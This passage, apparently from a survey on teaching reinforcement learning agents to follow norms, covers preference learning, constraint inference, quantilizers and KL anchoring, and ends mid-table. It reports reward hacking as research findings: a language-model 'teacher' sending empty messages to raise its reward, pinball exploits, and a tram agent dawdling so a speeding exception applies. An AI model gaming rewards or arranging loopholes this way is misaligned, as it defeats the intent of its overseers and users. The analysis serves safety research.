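In the first three cases, the inferred weights reproduced the demonstrator's policy exactly. In the fourth, the resulting policy was wrong in some states, and a decoy norm against being in the good cell received a weight of 0.066.

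The first row shows that an agent can copy behavior perfectly without learning the trade-off. The demonstrator goes straight through whenever the bad cell's weight is less than about 1.82 times the good cell's, so its behavior is the same for every ratio in that range. The error matters if the agent later has to choose between spending four steps in a bad cell and losing three steps in the good one. Ignoring discounting, the true weights give a loss of 4 × 0.5 = 2 for entering the bad cell and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for avoiding it, so the demonstrator would avoid it. The inferred weights give 1.3 and 2.0, so the agent would enter it.

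Kasenberg and Scheutz note that more varied demonstrations would make the weights more accurate. They also say the algorithm is impractical for real systems, because its running time grows exponentially with the number of norms.

### Asking which outcome is better

Demonstrations reveal a trade-off only where the demonstrator faced one. *MORAL* (Peschl et al.) learns the norms from demonstrations, then uses a person's choices to learn the trade-off. It learns a separate reward from each demonstrator and trains an agent on a weighted sum of these rewards, which can also include the task's own reward. During training, the person chooses between two recorded runs, and that choice updates a probability distribution over the weights.

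If w holds the weights and r(A) and r(B) hold the total rewards of two runs, the model assumes that the person prefers A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−w · (r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A earns 1 more point than B for the task, and B earns 1 more than A for the norm. A person with weights of 0.8 for the task and 0.2 for the norm would choose A about 65% of the time, and a person with the opposite weights would choose it 35% of the time. If the person chooses B, the plausibility of the second set of weights relative to the first rises by a factor of 1.8. If both gaps were 5 points, the factor would be 20. Changing the units of the rewards could therefore make a single answer seem decisive. To prevent this, Peschl and colleagues divide each reward learned from a demonstrator by the total that a policy imitating that demonstrator earns.

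They also prove a link to anchoring. For fixed weights, and with a bonus for varied choices, the best policy minimizes a weighted sum of its KL divergences from the demonstrators' behavior. When there is also a task reward, the person's answers in effect set the strength of each anchor. In the Diplomacy and driving studies, the designers chose that strength themselves.

In the first test, six people need escorting from a small grid, and the agent earns task reward for each step at a fire extinguisher. Peschl and colleagues trained a program to rescue people and used 50 of its runs as demonstrations. Another program answered the comparisons, always preferring the run with more rescues and breaking ties by time at the extinguisher. The table includes a method that learns a single reward from comparisons alone.

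| Method | Comparisons | People saved (of 6) | Steps at the extinguisher (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 25 | 5.76 | 40.1 |
| Comparisons only | 1,000 | 5.62 | 12.3 |

The second method received extra comparisons to make up for having neither the demonstrations nor the task reward. The result suggests that an agent can learn a trade-off from far fewer questions once it has learned the objectives being traded off.

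In a second test, an agent had to deliver packages, help people and clean tiles. By changing the answers, Peschl and colleagues could steer it to a wide range of priorities. The agent matched the intended priorities better with more questions when the algorithm chose ones whose answers would rule out many weights, but 50 random questions gave a worse match than 25. Making 10% of the answers random also sharply reduced accuracy.

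Both demonstrators in this test avoided breaking vases. When Peschl and colleagues removed the task reward and always answered in favor of more broken vases, the agent still learned to break fewer. The weights can't be negative, so no answer could reverse a norm that both demonstrators shared. This limit on the weights would not protect the norm from a task reward that ignores vases. In the main test, the agent broke more vases as the weight on delivery increased.

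*MORAL* relies on one person's answers, but people disagree about priorities. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) assumes that members of a society largely agree on what each value means but differ in how much it matters to them. People compare runs on each value separately and then overall. The algorithm groups people with similar priorities and learns one set of weights and one policy per group. The tests again used simulated societies.

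Lee and Cho's *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trains one language model to serve many mixes of helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, leaving each user to choose the mix. Automatically chosen weights can instead reflect where the model still has most to learn, whatever its users' priorities are. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), for example, training moved weight from conciseness to accuracy because conciseness was easier to learn.

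### Trade-offs that people regret

A person who breaks a norm may wish they hadn't. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues give the example of an impulse to eat a large piece of cake, which a person can override by remembering that too much sugar is unhealthy. An algorithm that observed someone giving in every day would infer that they care more about cake than about health. It could not distinguish a considered priority from a habit the person was trying to break.

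The 2021 paper proposes that an agent could use a model of human trade-offs either to mirror people's decisions or to alert them to decisions they might improve. The second use assumes that some of the observed trade-offs are errors, which an agent that mirrors people would repeat. For example, if the compromise effect makes people more willing to accept a violation when a third option is added, an agent that copies them will break the norm more often because of an option it never takes. Ecoffet and Lehman treated a similar sensitivity to irrelevant options as a flaw in variance voting.

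Asking people to compare outcomes partly addresses this problem, because it lets them judge a choice away from the temptation. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues favor repeated questions partly because answering them encourages self-reflection. They add that rewards learned from observed behavior may separate the best conduct from everything else without ranking the rest. An agent needs that ranking when two norms conflict and every option breaks one of them.

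Comparisons can mislead in the other direction, because the person answering doesn't experience the drawbacks of complying with the norm. Someone might always prefer the run in which a delivery robot waits for pedestrians, then switch the robot off when their own parcels arrive late. The experiments above can't show whether people's actions or their answers are the better guide, because programs supplied both.

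### When the stakes change

Even a trade-off that people endorse may not carry over to new situations. In the detour example, 99% compliance gave a penalty of 12.6 for entering blue cells. An agent with this penalty would cross blue to avoid a detour that would lose it 20 points. The demonstrators might have refused to cross even to save 40 points, but they never faced that choice.

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose people speed on 5% of trips, always because of a medical emergency, and the data don't record emergencies. If speeding saves g points on a typical trip, the best-fitting penalty is about g + 2.9. An agent that maximizes reward would then never speed on a typical trip, and would speed in an emergency only if the task reward reflected the urgency. The people were following a rule with an exception, which a single penalty can't represent if the features don't include the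 exception.

A learned penalty also depends on the scale of the task reward, as the Pac-Man weights did. If a designer doubles the reward lost per step and leaves the penalty unchanged, the robot will take at most half as many extra steps to avoid a violation. Rescaling the penalty corrects this if only the units have changed. If each step really matters more, perhaps because the robot's battery is low, only the people concerned can say whether the robot should now break the norm to save fewer steps than before.

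The learned rewards can also fail even if the stakes stay the same. Peschl and colleagues found that training a new agent on them reduced performance. This suggests that the rewards were reliable mainly in the states that the original policy visited, a problem that new weights would not fix.

A partial remedy is to track every set of weights that fits the evidence. *MORAL* maintains a distribution over weights but trains the agent on their average, which hides any disagreement among them. In the 3 by 3 grid, the demonstrator's direct route was consistent with any ratio below about 1.82, but the choice between four steps in a bad cell and three lost steps in a good one depends on whether the ratio is above 0.75. An agent that tracked the whole range could detect that the demonstrations didn't settle this choice and ask someone before acting. Kasenberg and Scheutz similarly suggest that agents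 pose new moral dilemmas to people to learn how they rank their norms.

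## Does the learned policy capture the norm or the demonstrator's own goals?

People pursue their own goals while following a norm, so a record of their behavior reflects both. If an action never appears in the record, it may be forbidden, or it may not have served anyone's goals. In the Pac-Man tests by Neufeld and colleagues, for example, the agent that had learned to avoid all ghosts broke the norm almost as rarely as the norm policy π_C. An algorithm that learned from this agent's games would probably infer a norm against eating ghosts, although nothing in the agent's training forbade it.

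### One record, two explanations

Suppose ten people walk from a park gate to a café, and each chooses a route with probability proportional to e^(−minutes), so faster routes are more likely. Seven take the path, three take the footbridge, and nobody crosses the lawn or goes round the lake. The table shows what three explanations of these choices predict.

| Route | Minutes | Lawn dry and allowed | Lawn dry and forbidden | Lawn allowed but waterlogged (10 minutes) |
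|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 2 | 66% | 0 | 0.07% |
| Path | 3 | 24% | 73% | 73% |
| Footbridge | 4 | 9% | 27% | 27% |
| Round the lake | 8 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The first explanation fits badly, since under it two-thirds of the walkers should have crossed the lawn. The other two fit equally well, and telling them apart would take thousands of walkers. But once the lawn dries out, an agent that learned a ban would stay off the grass, while an agent that learned that the lawn is slow would cross it.

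The lake route is also missing from the record, but it is so slow that even if it is allowed, there is a 95% chance that none of the ten walkers would take it.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) proved that this ambiguity arises more generally. They considered agents whose average violations must stay under a cap. If some policy stays strictly under the cap and the agent also earns a bonus for varying its choices, its best policy is the same as that of an unconstrained agent that receives a fixed penalty per violation. More demonstrations from the same environment therefore can't distinguish the two agents. They warn that a reward with such a penalty built in may stop working when the environment or the cap changes.

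### An objection from philosophy

Knoks and Slavkovik call a policy moral only if it maximizes a reward made up only of moral considerations, but the reward behind π_C also penalizes losing the game, about a quarter as much as eating a ghost. By this measure, a player who spares every ghost and loses has behaved worse than one who spares every ghost and wins. They conclude there is no principled basis for calling π_C's behavior moral.

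They are more favorable to Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' work on ethical embedding, which they judge by a 2026 version. That version ranks several values and gives each its own reward. Moral terms apply to this design, and the separate rewards allow an action to be described as good in one respect and bad in another.

Knoks and Slavkovik still see two problems. A fixed ranking can't reflect how moral priorities depend on the situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other cases keeping a promise might matter more than someone's welfare. The design also counts the agent's own task as an ethical value and lets it rank above others, so training may favor the task over a moral value. The second problem doesn't affect the 2021 version of ethical embedding, where the task reward is only used to choose between policies that are already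 fully ethical.

A separate moral reward can still favor terrible acts. Knoks and Slavkovik also discuss a toy problem by Abel and colleagues in which an agent doesn't know whether baking cakes or killing people is ethical. In one possible state, killing three people earns 3 points. Knoks and Slavkovik call this moral theory very odd, but count the separate moral reward as a strength of the design. Their criterion, which they say shouldn't be decisive, therefore concerns how a designer organizes the rewards, and someone still has to check what the moral reward favors.

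### A norm policy has to know how to play

The best defense of the orchestration work is that a norm policy is useless if it can't play the game. If the reward only penalized eating ghosts, every game without a violation would have the same value. A policy trained on it might hide in a corner or run into a dangerous ghost, since neither breaks the norm. The orchestrator puts π_C in control while ghosts are scared, when Pac-Man still has to survive and eat dots. The text-game agents under full norm control couldn't play well and scored no better than random.

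This is a good reason for π_C to pursue both goals, but it doesn't justify combining them in a single reward. The program that supplied the demonstrations learned from the game's score and a separate penalty. If the designers could recover the penalty alone, they could train π_C on the score and that penalty, and they would know which part was the norm.

Separating the norm from the demonstrator's goals would also have practical benefits. The orchestrator's weight λ balances the game's reward against a learned reward that also counts dots and wins, so changing λ affects more than the norm. And if the task changed so that Pac-Man had to leave the dots uneaten, π_C would still make it eat them, because the learned reward doesn't distinguish the demonstrator's goals from its norm.

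### Attributing only unexplained avoidance to a norm

Constraint inference is an attempt to recover the norm separately. The designer specifies the task reward, and the algorithm looks for constraints that explain why the demonstrators avoided some rewarded behavior. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu et al., 2024) defines the field as inferring the implicit constraints that experts follow from their demonstrations. The approach suits tasks like driving, where it is easy to reward a quick arrival but hard to list everything the car must not do.

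In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) calculate how much more probable each possible constraint would make the demonstrations. In the park, the designer assumes that crossing the lawn takes 2 minutes, which implies that 66.4% of walkers would cross it. Banning the lawn makes every other route, including each of the ten observed walks, 1/(1 − 0.664), or about 2.98, times as likely. The whole record therefore becomes 2.98¹⁰, or about 55,000, times as likely.

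A ban on the lake route would make the record only 1.02 times as likely, because the model predicted almost no walkers there. A ban on the path is impossible, since seven people used it. The best single constraint is therefore the one that rules out as much of the expected behavior as possible without ruling out anything the demonstrators did.

Banning behavior that the demonstrators never showed doesn't worsen the model's fit, so the best-fitting model would forbid everything they didn't do. To prevent this, Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time and stop when the next one would reduce the KL divergence between the record and the model's predictions by no more than a threshold, usually 0.1. The reduction, which is the logarithm of the factor calculated above, is 1.09 for banning the lawn and 0.005 for then banning the lake.

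A threshold of 0.1 means the algorithm adds a ban only if the model gives more than about 9.5% of the remaining probability to behavior that would break it. More demonstrations don't change this. The algorithm would therefore never learn a norm against something few people would do anyway, such as pushing a stranger into the lake, however serious the act. Similarly, in a simulated grid with the goal in the bottom-right corner, the algorithm found several of the planted constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because hardly any demonstrator would have made that move.

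### When the assumed task reward is wrong

The calculation depends on the designer's estimate of what the demonstrators wanted. In the park, three different errors are possible:

- **A false norm.** The lawn is allowed but waterlogged, and the designer still assumes that crossing takes 2 minutes. The algorithm infers a ban, with the same factor of 55,000 in its favor.
- **A missed norm.** The lawn is dry and forbidden, but the designer assumes that crossing takes 10 minutes. A ban now improves the fit by only 0.0007, so the algorithm doesn't add it.
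- **The wrong scale.** The designer gets the times right but assumes that people care about each minute only a tenth as much. The model then expects 24% of walkers to go round the lake once the lawn is off limits. A ban on the lake route improves the fit by 0.28, so the algorithm forbids that too.

Scobee and Sastry reduced this problem in a test with 16 volunteers, who walked across a room-like space with an obstacle on the floor. The researchers learned the task reward from people walking through the same space without the obstacle, rather than guessing it. The algorithm then detected the obstacle, although it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others. To apply this design to a norm, researchers would need to observe people doing the same task where the norm doesn't apply, for example by comparing drivers on public roads with drivers on a closed track.

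The method also requires demonstrations without any violations, so if one walker in a thousand crosses the lawn, the algorithm can't infer a ban on crossing it. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* allows for such violations by learning penalties instead of bans.

Even if the task reward is correct, an inferred constraint need not be a norm. Scobee and Sastry use "constraint" for both legal and physical limits. In their example, a car never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a traveler who avoids the shorter of two bridges because a lion is on it. It is useful for the agent to learn to avoid that bridge too, but crossing it would be dangerous rather than wrong. An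 inferred constraint may also reflect a demonstrator's unusual caution. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, address this for actions with uncertain outcomes by estimating the demonstrator's risk tolerance along with the constraints.

Constraint inference therefore separates the goals the designer knows about from all other reasons for avoiding something. It would give Knoks and Slavkovik the separate component they ask for, but people would still have to decide whether that component is moral.

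### Changing the task or the conditions

An algorithm that fails to separate norms from goals may appear to work until the task changes. Anwar and colleagues trained a neural network to rate each action in each state from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). An agent maximizes the task reward within the limits set by the current ratings, and the network then lowers its ratings for actions that the agent takes more often than the demonstrators do. The two steps repeat until the agent behaves like the demonstrators.

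In one test by Anwar and colleagues, a simulated four-legged robot had to learn from simulated demonstrators to stay out of a region behind its starting point. Their method and an alternative adapted from imitation learning both matched the demonstrators' performance. They then applied the learned limits to a robot with two disabled legs and to a different robot that moved in circles. Only their own method still reached expert level. Agents using the alternative's limits broke no constraints but earned less reward than agents that ignored the constraints. Those limits probably ruled out much that the original demonstrators just had no reason to do.

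For the test with the circling robot, Anwar and colleagues learned the limits again from position alone, because the two robots have only their position in common. This helped the algorithm by specifying in advance that the constraint depended on where the robot was.

It also matters whether the designer stores what the algorithm learns as a penalty or as a limit. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two routes. The unsafe route earns 2 and the safe one earns 1, but the expert takes the safe one. A penalty of 1.1 on the unsafe route explains this choice by reducing that route's value to 0.9. If the rewards later change to 2.1 and 0.9, the unsafe route is worth 1 after the penalty, so the agent takes it. A limit that bans the unsafe route would still keep the agent on the safe one after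 the rewards change.

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in four simulated grids. When they raised the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15 and made movement less predictable, agents with learned penalties entered forbidden areas, while agents with learned limits stayed out. But limits take more data to learn. In the paper's bounds, they need 1/(1 − γ)² times as much, or 100 times as much at a discount factor of 0.9. The guarantee also applies only to absolute limits, not to caps that allow some violations.

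In the analysis by Yue and colleagues, an action the expert avoided must have a cost only if it would have earned more reward than what the expert did. An avoided action that would not have earned more could be either allowed or forbidden. This ambiguity is harmless while the agent does the same task, but the action may become worthwhile in another one.

One solution is to observe people with different goals. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot that must not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. In the park, someone going to a boathouse might take the lake route, which would show that the route is allowed. Wu and Lin similarly proposed using data from people doing unrelated things.

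More goals wouldn't settle the question about the lawn, because waterlogged ground slows everyone down, so the designer needs observations from a dry day. Similarly, according to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), demonstrations from as few as two environments can identify the reward if actions have sufficiently different effects in each. The paper introduces algorithms for choosing which environments to observe. Norms may be harder to identify than rewards because they can change with the conditions too. If the park's rule is to stay off the grass only when it is wet, people will cross on dry days and the designer may wrongly conclude that there is no rule.

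Another difficulty is that people avoid situations that would force them to break a constraint later. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proved that under idealized conditions, constraint inference recovers all the states from which a violation is inevitable, as well as the violations themselves. Suppose a car is heading straight for a tree at 20 m/s and can't steer away. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it needs 25 meters to stop, so a safe driver at that speed never gets closer than that. The algorithm therefore learns that a car at that speed must stay at least 25 meters away, when the actual constraint is not to hit the tree.

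Such a limit depends on the demonstrator's abilities. A truck that brakes half as hard needs 50 meters to stop, so it could comply with the learned limit 30 meters from the tree and still hit it. A careful Pac-Man player would avoid being trapped between two ghosts when they become scared. The algorithm might then treat being between two ghosts as a violation, even for a faster player who could escape.

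### What simulated demonstrators can show

Apart from the 16 volunteers, the demonstrators in these tests were programs, and the researchers had planted the constraints themselves, so they knew which constraints were real. Scobee and Sastry could therefore count how many of the inferred constraints were false. With fewer than 10 demonstrations and a very low threshold, their algorithm could reproduce the demonstrators' behavior closely while inferring many false constraints. If they had only had human data, they might have mistaken the close match for success.

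However, a simulation removes much of what makes human behavior hard to interpret. The demonstrators all follow the same rule, and the algorithm usually receives the same task reward that produced their behavior. In Scobee and Sastry's grid, even the demonstrators' random variation followed the formula the algorithm assumed. In the Pac-Man experiment, the algorithm also received the right features in advance.

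Recovering a norm that the experimenter planted in the data shows that an algorithm can work when its assumptions hold. It isn't evidence that human data contain norms in a form the algorithm could recover.

Researchers could run stronger tests in simulation by giving the algorithm a slightly wrong task reward, or demonstrators that follow no norm, and counting how often it infers a norm anyway. Noothigattu and colleagues did something similar when they ran their algorithm on games played by the reward policy π_R, and it correctly gave eating ghosts a positive weight. This was an easy case because π_R had learned to eat ghosts. The agent that avoided all ghosts would be a harder test, since any norm inferred from its games would be false.

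With human data, researchers need some other source of information about the norm. They could infer constraints from a group's behavior, then ask the same people which avoided actions they consider wrong and which they had no reason to take. Scobee and Sastry didn't need to ask their volunteers, because the obstacle was visible on the floor.

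## Does the norm hold in new situations and under strong reward pressure?

Demonstrations cover only some of the situations an agent will face. In the others, the agent has to generalize from what it learned. A strong reward can lead it into the situations where the norm model is least reliable.

### One unfamiliar state, three designs

Suppose a delivery robot comes across someone who has fainted on the pavement, a situation that never occurred in its human demonstrations. It can drive around the person, or it can gain 2 points of reward for saving time by squeezing past and running over their hand.

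Without recorded actions for this state, ethics shaping treats both options as equally likely human choices and adds no penalty or bonus, so the robot follows the task reward and squeezes past. If the designer had described states more coarsely, for example as "person ahead", the counts from encounters with standing people would have applied here too.

Inverse reinforcement learning can extend a norm to new states through its features. If "touches a person" has a learned weight of −50, the robot goes around the person. But if the features separate pedestrians from objects on the ground, and the robot mistakes the person lying down for an object with a weight of −1, squeezing past still gains 1 point. A feature for people lying down would not have helped, because no route in the training data passed such a person and any weight on that feature would fit the data equally well.

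An imitation policy is usually a neural network, which produces probabilities for any state. Suppose people would squeeze past once in 1,000 cases, but the network gives this a probability of 10%. With anchoring at λ = 1, a reward gain of 2 raises the probability to about 45%. If the network's estimate had been correct, the robot would squeeze past only 0.7% of the time.

Singh and colleagues found that a learned score ranked episodes incorrectly outside the range of its training data. They fitted a network to preferences between episodes of their survival game, where a hand-written rule favored the episode with fewer violations. For the norm against attacking distant creatures, no episode in the data contained more than one violation. At a game return of 40, the network scored an episode with three violations at −21.9 and one with a single violation at −26.2, so the worse episode ranked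 higher.

With counts, a designer can at least detect the problem, because a state without data has a total count of zero. The robot can then stop or call for help. If a network assigns an action a probability of 10%, that could mean that one person in ten takes the action, or that the network had no relevant data.

### Searching for the norm model's mistakes

Even a small error rate in a norm model can matter a great deal once an agent searches for reward. Suppose a robot can choose among 10,000 plans, 1,000 of which break the norm, and the norm model rejects 99% of those and none of the others. That leaves 9,000 plans that comply with the norm and 10 that break it. A robot that picked one at random would break the norm about 0.1% of the time. But if breaking the norm always earns more than complying, a robot that picks the most rewarding plan will break it every time.

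Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied a related effect by optimizing an imperfect stand-in for a "real" reward. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) reports that Gao and colleagues found that the real reward rises and then falls, following a roughly quadratic curve, as the agent moves away from its starting policy.

### Quantilizers

One response is to limit how hard the agent searches for high-reward actions. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the quantilizer, a design by institute researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer starts from a distribution over actions, such as how often people take each one. It ranks the actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities.

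Carey (2019) states in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* that a quantilizer takes any given action at most 1/q times as often as people do. This property makes quantilization useful because, if harm can't be negative, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times people's.

Suppose the robot has four ways to cross a crowded square:

| Plan | How often people choose it | Reward | Harm |
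|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at the edge | 60% | 5 | 0 |
| Follow the crowd | 30% | 7 | 0 |
| Weave between people | 9% | 9 | 0 |
| Force a way through | 1% | 12 | 100 |

At q = 0.1, the top tenth consists of forcing (1%) and weaving (9%), so the robot forces its way through 10% of the time.

| Agent | Expected reward | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 6.03 | 1 |
| q = 0.5 | 7.06 | 2 |
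| q = 0.1 | 9.3 | 10 |
| q = 0.01 | 12 | 100 |

Harm reaches the bound in every row because the most rewarding plan is also the harmful one. If reward and harm are in the same units, q = 0.5 is slightly better overall than imitation (5.06 versus 5.03), while q = 0.1 is much worse, at −0.7. So the designer needs some idea of how much harm people cause before choosing q.

The bound holds however large the reward is. If people break a norm 2% of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer breaks it at most 20% of the time, whereas an anchored agent breaks it almost always if the gain in reward is large enough. Taylor also proved that no other strategy gives a better worst-case guarantee when the designer knows only that harm can't be negative and that people cause little of it on average. *When to use quantilization* explains that the second assumption is reasonable because a teacher may forget to include some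 failures in the reward, but shouldn't be committing those failures often.

The guarantee weakens when the agent makes many choices in a row, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose people carry out a harmful five-step plan one time in a million. An agent that applies q = 0.1 separately at each step could make every step ten times as likely, which would make the whole plan 100,000 times as likely and raise its probability to one in ten. Treating the whole plan as a single choice restores the tenfold limit, but the agent then has to rank and sample whole plans.

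Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using demonstrations from real people. In each task, the stated reward was a poor measure of what the designer wanted. In Video Pinball, for example, a player can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table, and Carey assumed the designer disapproved of this. Agents trained only on the stated reward exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better on the true objective.

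Plain imitation was a stronger baseline. It did somewhat better than the quantilizers in two of the three tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theory provided a guarantee. A quantilizer (q = 0.01) clearly outperformed it only in the third task, which used a simulated hopping robot. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong. A shortage of data was probably one difficulty for the quantilizers, since a 0.1-quantilizer with 380 recorded pinball games learns from only 38 of them.

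The design also depends on where its distribution comes from. In the online discussion *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, one participant doubts that quantilizing a model trained to generate human-like output improves performance enough to justify the added risk. Another replies that it should be compared with systems that don't start from such a model, and only where the training data are safe. Safe data may still not be enough, because if a learned model wrongly gives a harmful action a probability of 1%, a 0.1-quantilizer can take it 10% of the time, even if no person ever would.

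### Close to the model, far from the people

Cohen and colleagues argue that anchoring has the same weakness. The designer wants the agent to stay close to trusted people but can only measure its distance from a model of them. Suppose people never run over the hand, the model gives this a probability of 1%, and the agent does it 5% of the time. Divergence from the model is then 0.01 for the people and 0.04 for the agent, but the agent's divergence from the people is infinite. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best anchored policy multiplies the model's probabilities, including the mistaken ones, by a factor that grows with reward.

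More data would lower the 1% in familiar states, but the theorem by Cohen and colleagues concerns unfamiliar ones. It assumes an idealized predictor that treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of people's behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that describes people well, there is a second one that makes the same predictions until some event happens for the first time, and then predicts reward-seeking behavior. The second program is longer, so it starts with less weight, but no data from before the event can lower its weight relative to the first.

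By the theorem, when an event happens for the first time, some policy earns nearly the most reward the agent expects to be possible while keeping its KL divergence from the predictor below a limit. That limit depends on how many bits it takes to describe the goal, the event and a technical term that combines the reward target with the predictor's record so far. It doesn't depend on how well the demonstrators behaved or on how long the agent keeps acting afterwards.

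The agent can continue indefinitely because it uses up most of the permitted divergence at the start. Suppose the predictor gives the reward-seeking program a weight of 1 in 1,000, and the ordinary programs give each of the agent's new actions a probability of 1%.

| Action after the event | Predictor's probability | KL added |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.1% | 4.5 |
| Second | 10% | 2.3 |
| Third | 91% | 0.09 |
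| Fourth | 99.9% | 0.001 |

Each odd action is evidence for the reward-seeking program, so the predictor assigns a higher probability to the next one. The total never exceeds ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

Adding demonstrations helps very slowly, because it rules out only events that have already occurred. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

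The experiment used Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. One copy played a student, and the agent played a teacher. A second model rated how positive the student's replies were from 0 to 1, and higher ratings gave the agent more reward. A fixed KL budget, rather than a penalty, limited how far the agent could diverge from Mixtral in each conversation of 256 tokens (short pieces of text).

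With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, each of which earned a neutral 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. The budget-10 teacher sent empty messages less consistently. Both teachers used most of their budget in the first few turns, as in the table above. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the budget-20 teacher's in 89% of comparisons and to the budget-10 teacher's in 85%.

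If every trusted teacher's conversation were equally likely to serve as a template, a budget of 10 would be enough to single out one in about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. They infer that the agent was farther from people than from the model, but they had no trusted teachers to measure against. Mixtral also isn't the idealized predictor, and a silent teacher breaks no particular norm. The experiment supports the mechanism, in which the agent switches early to a simple pattern and then continues it using little more of the budget, but it doesn't confirm that a catastrophic policy would be equally easy to reach.

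They still prefer KL to the alternatives. Under a limit on total variation distance, which measures differences in probability rather than ratios, the agent would add probability only to the most rewarding actions, even if its model of people were perfect.

To address this, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic model, which keeps every explanation of people's behavior that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three explanations give running over the hand probabilities of 10%, 2% and 0. The pessimistic model gives it 0 and gives going round 90%. With the remaining 10% probability, the robot asks a person for help. These requests become rarer over time. As long as the true explanation is among those kept, staying close to this model is at least as strict as staying close to people's actual behavior. Nobody yet has a practical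 way to train such a model. Cohen and colleagues think a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a mistake could be catastrophic.

### Arranging for the norm not to apply

An agent under reward pressure can also avoid the conditions under which a norm applies, without violating the norm. Alcaraz (2026) calls this norm avoidance in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on norm-following agents, and compares it to adopting a dog during the COVID-19 lockdowns because dog owners could go out for walks.

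One of his examples is a tram that must keep to the speed limit unless it is running late. If it waits at a stop to collect more passengers, it becomes late and may then speed. The tram earns more this way and commits no violation. Raising the weight on the norm therefore does not change its behavior, and ethical embedding would give the tram a perfect norm score.

Alcaraz's definition covers an agent that does what a norm usually forbids after an exception has suspended the norm. One excuse is that something outside the agent's control caused the exception and there was no compliant way to reach the goal. The other is that the exception arose while the agent was properly pursuing another goal that it could not reach otherwise. As printed, the definition seems to require both, but his examples make sense only if one is enough.

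The remedy uses strict priority. The agent learns separate values for violations, for exceptions and for acting against a suspended norm. It is responsible for an exception if another available action would have made that exception less likely. Alcaraz tested three versions:

- **Lex** first minimizes violations, then the use of exceptions for which the agent is responsible, and only then maximizes reward.
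- **Lex-C** also tries to reach its goals by the most compliant route before it considers reward.
- **Lex-O** additionally accepts exceptions that arose in pursuit of another goal.

In six small test cases, the reward-maximizing policy behaved correctly once, Lex four times, Lex-C five times and Lex-O every time. Lex failed, for example, when an obstacle blocked the road. It had not caused the obstruction, so it drove on the pavement even though a detour was available. Lex-C took the detour but failed in a case where sharing energy with its neighbors entitled an agent to buy more. Alcaraz thinks the agent should buy, and suggests that anyone who disagrees use Lex-C.

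That disagreement points to the main difficulty, deciding what counts as a legitimate goal. If a designer listed "own a dog" as a goal, Lex-O would excuse adopting one during a lockdown. The test cases also had no randomness, and Alcaraz wrote both them and the correct answers.

He expects methods based on demonstrations to escape the problem if the demonstrations contain no norm avoidance. This is plausible for an agent that only copies the demonstrations. But suppose tram drivers speed only when they are genuinely late, and inverse reinforcement learning finds a penalty for speeding when on time and none for speeding when late. An agent that adds this penalty to a reward for carrying passengers still has the same reason to dawdle. Ethics shaping would discourage dawdling only if the data included enough drivers leaving that stop on time.

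### An average that hides severe episodes

Whichever norm the agent learns, an average violation count can make it look safer than it is. Consider three invented agents that each commit 50 violations in 100 episodes:

| Agent | Average | Episodes with a violation | Average in the worst tenth | Worst episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 10% | 5 | 5 |
| C | 0.5 | 1% | 5 | 50 |

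All three have the same average. C has the smallest share of episodes with a violation, but its one bad episode is the most severe. The worst tenth of episodes distinguishes A from B but not B from C, so an evaluation needs the whole distribution.

Singh and colleagues train on the same principle. Their score multiplies an episode's return by a factor that is close to 1 while violations stay within an allowance and close to 0 beyond it, then subtracts 1 per violation. With an allowance of one, an episode with a return of 34 scores about 32.9 after one kill and about −1.9 after two. A limit on the average number of kills per episode treats two episodes with one kill each the same as one clean episode and one with two kills, but under this score the first pair averages about 32.9 and the second about 16.

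Here are their results for the norm against killing harmless creatures, from about 2,400 test episodes per agent:

| Agent | Average return | At least one kill | Two or more kills |
|---|---|---|---|
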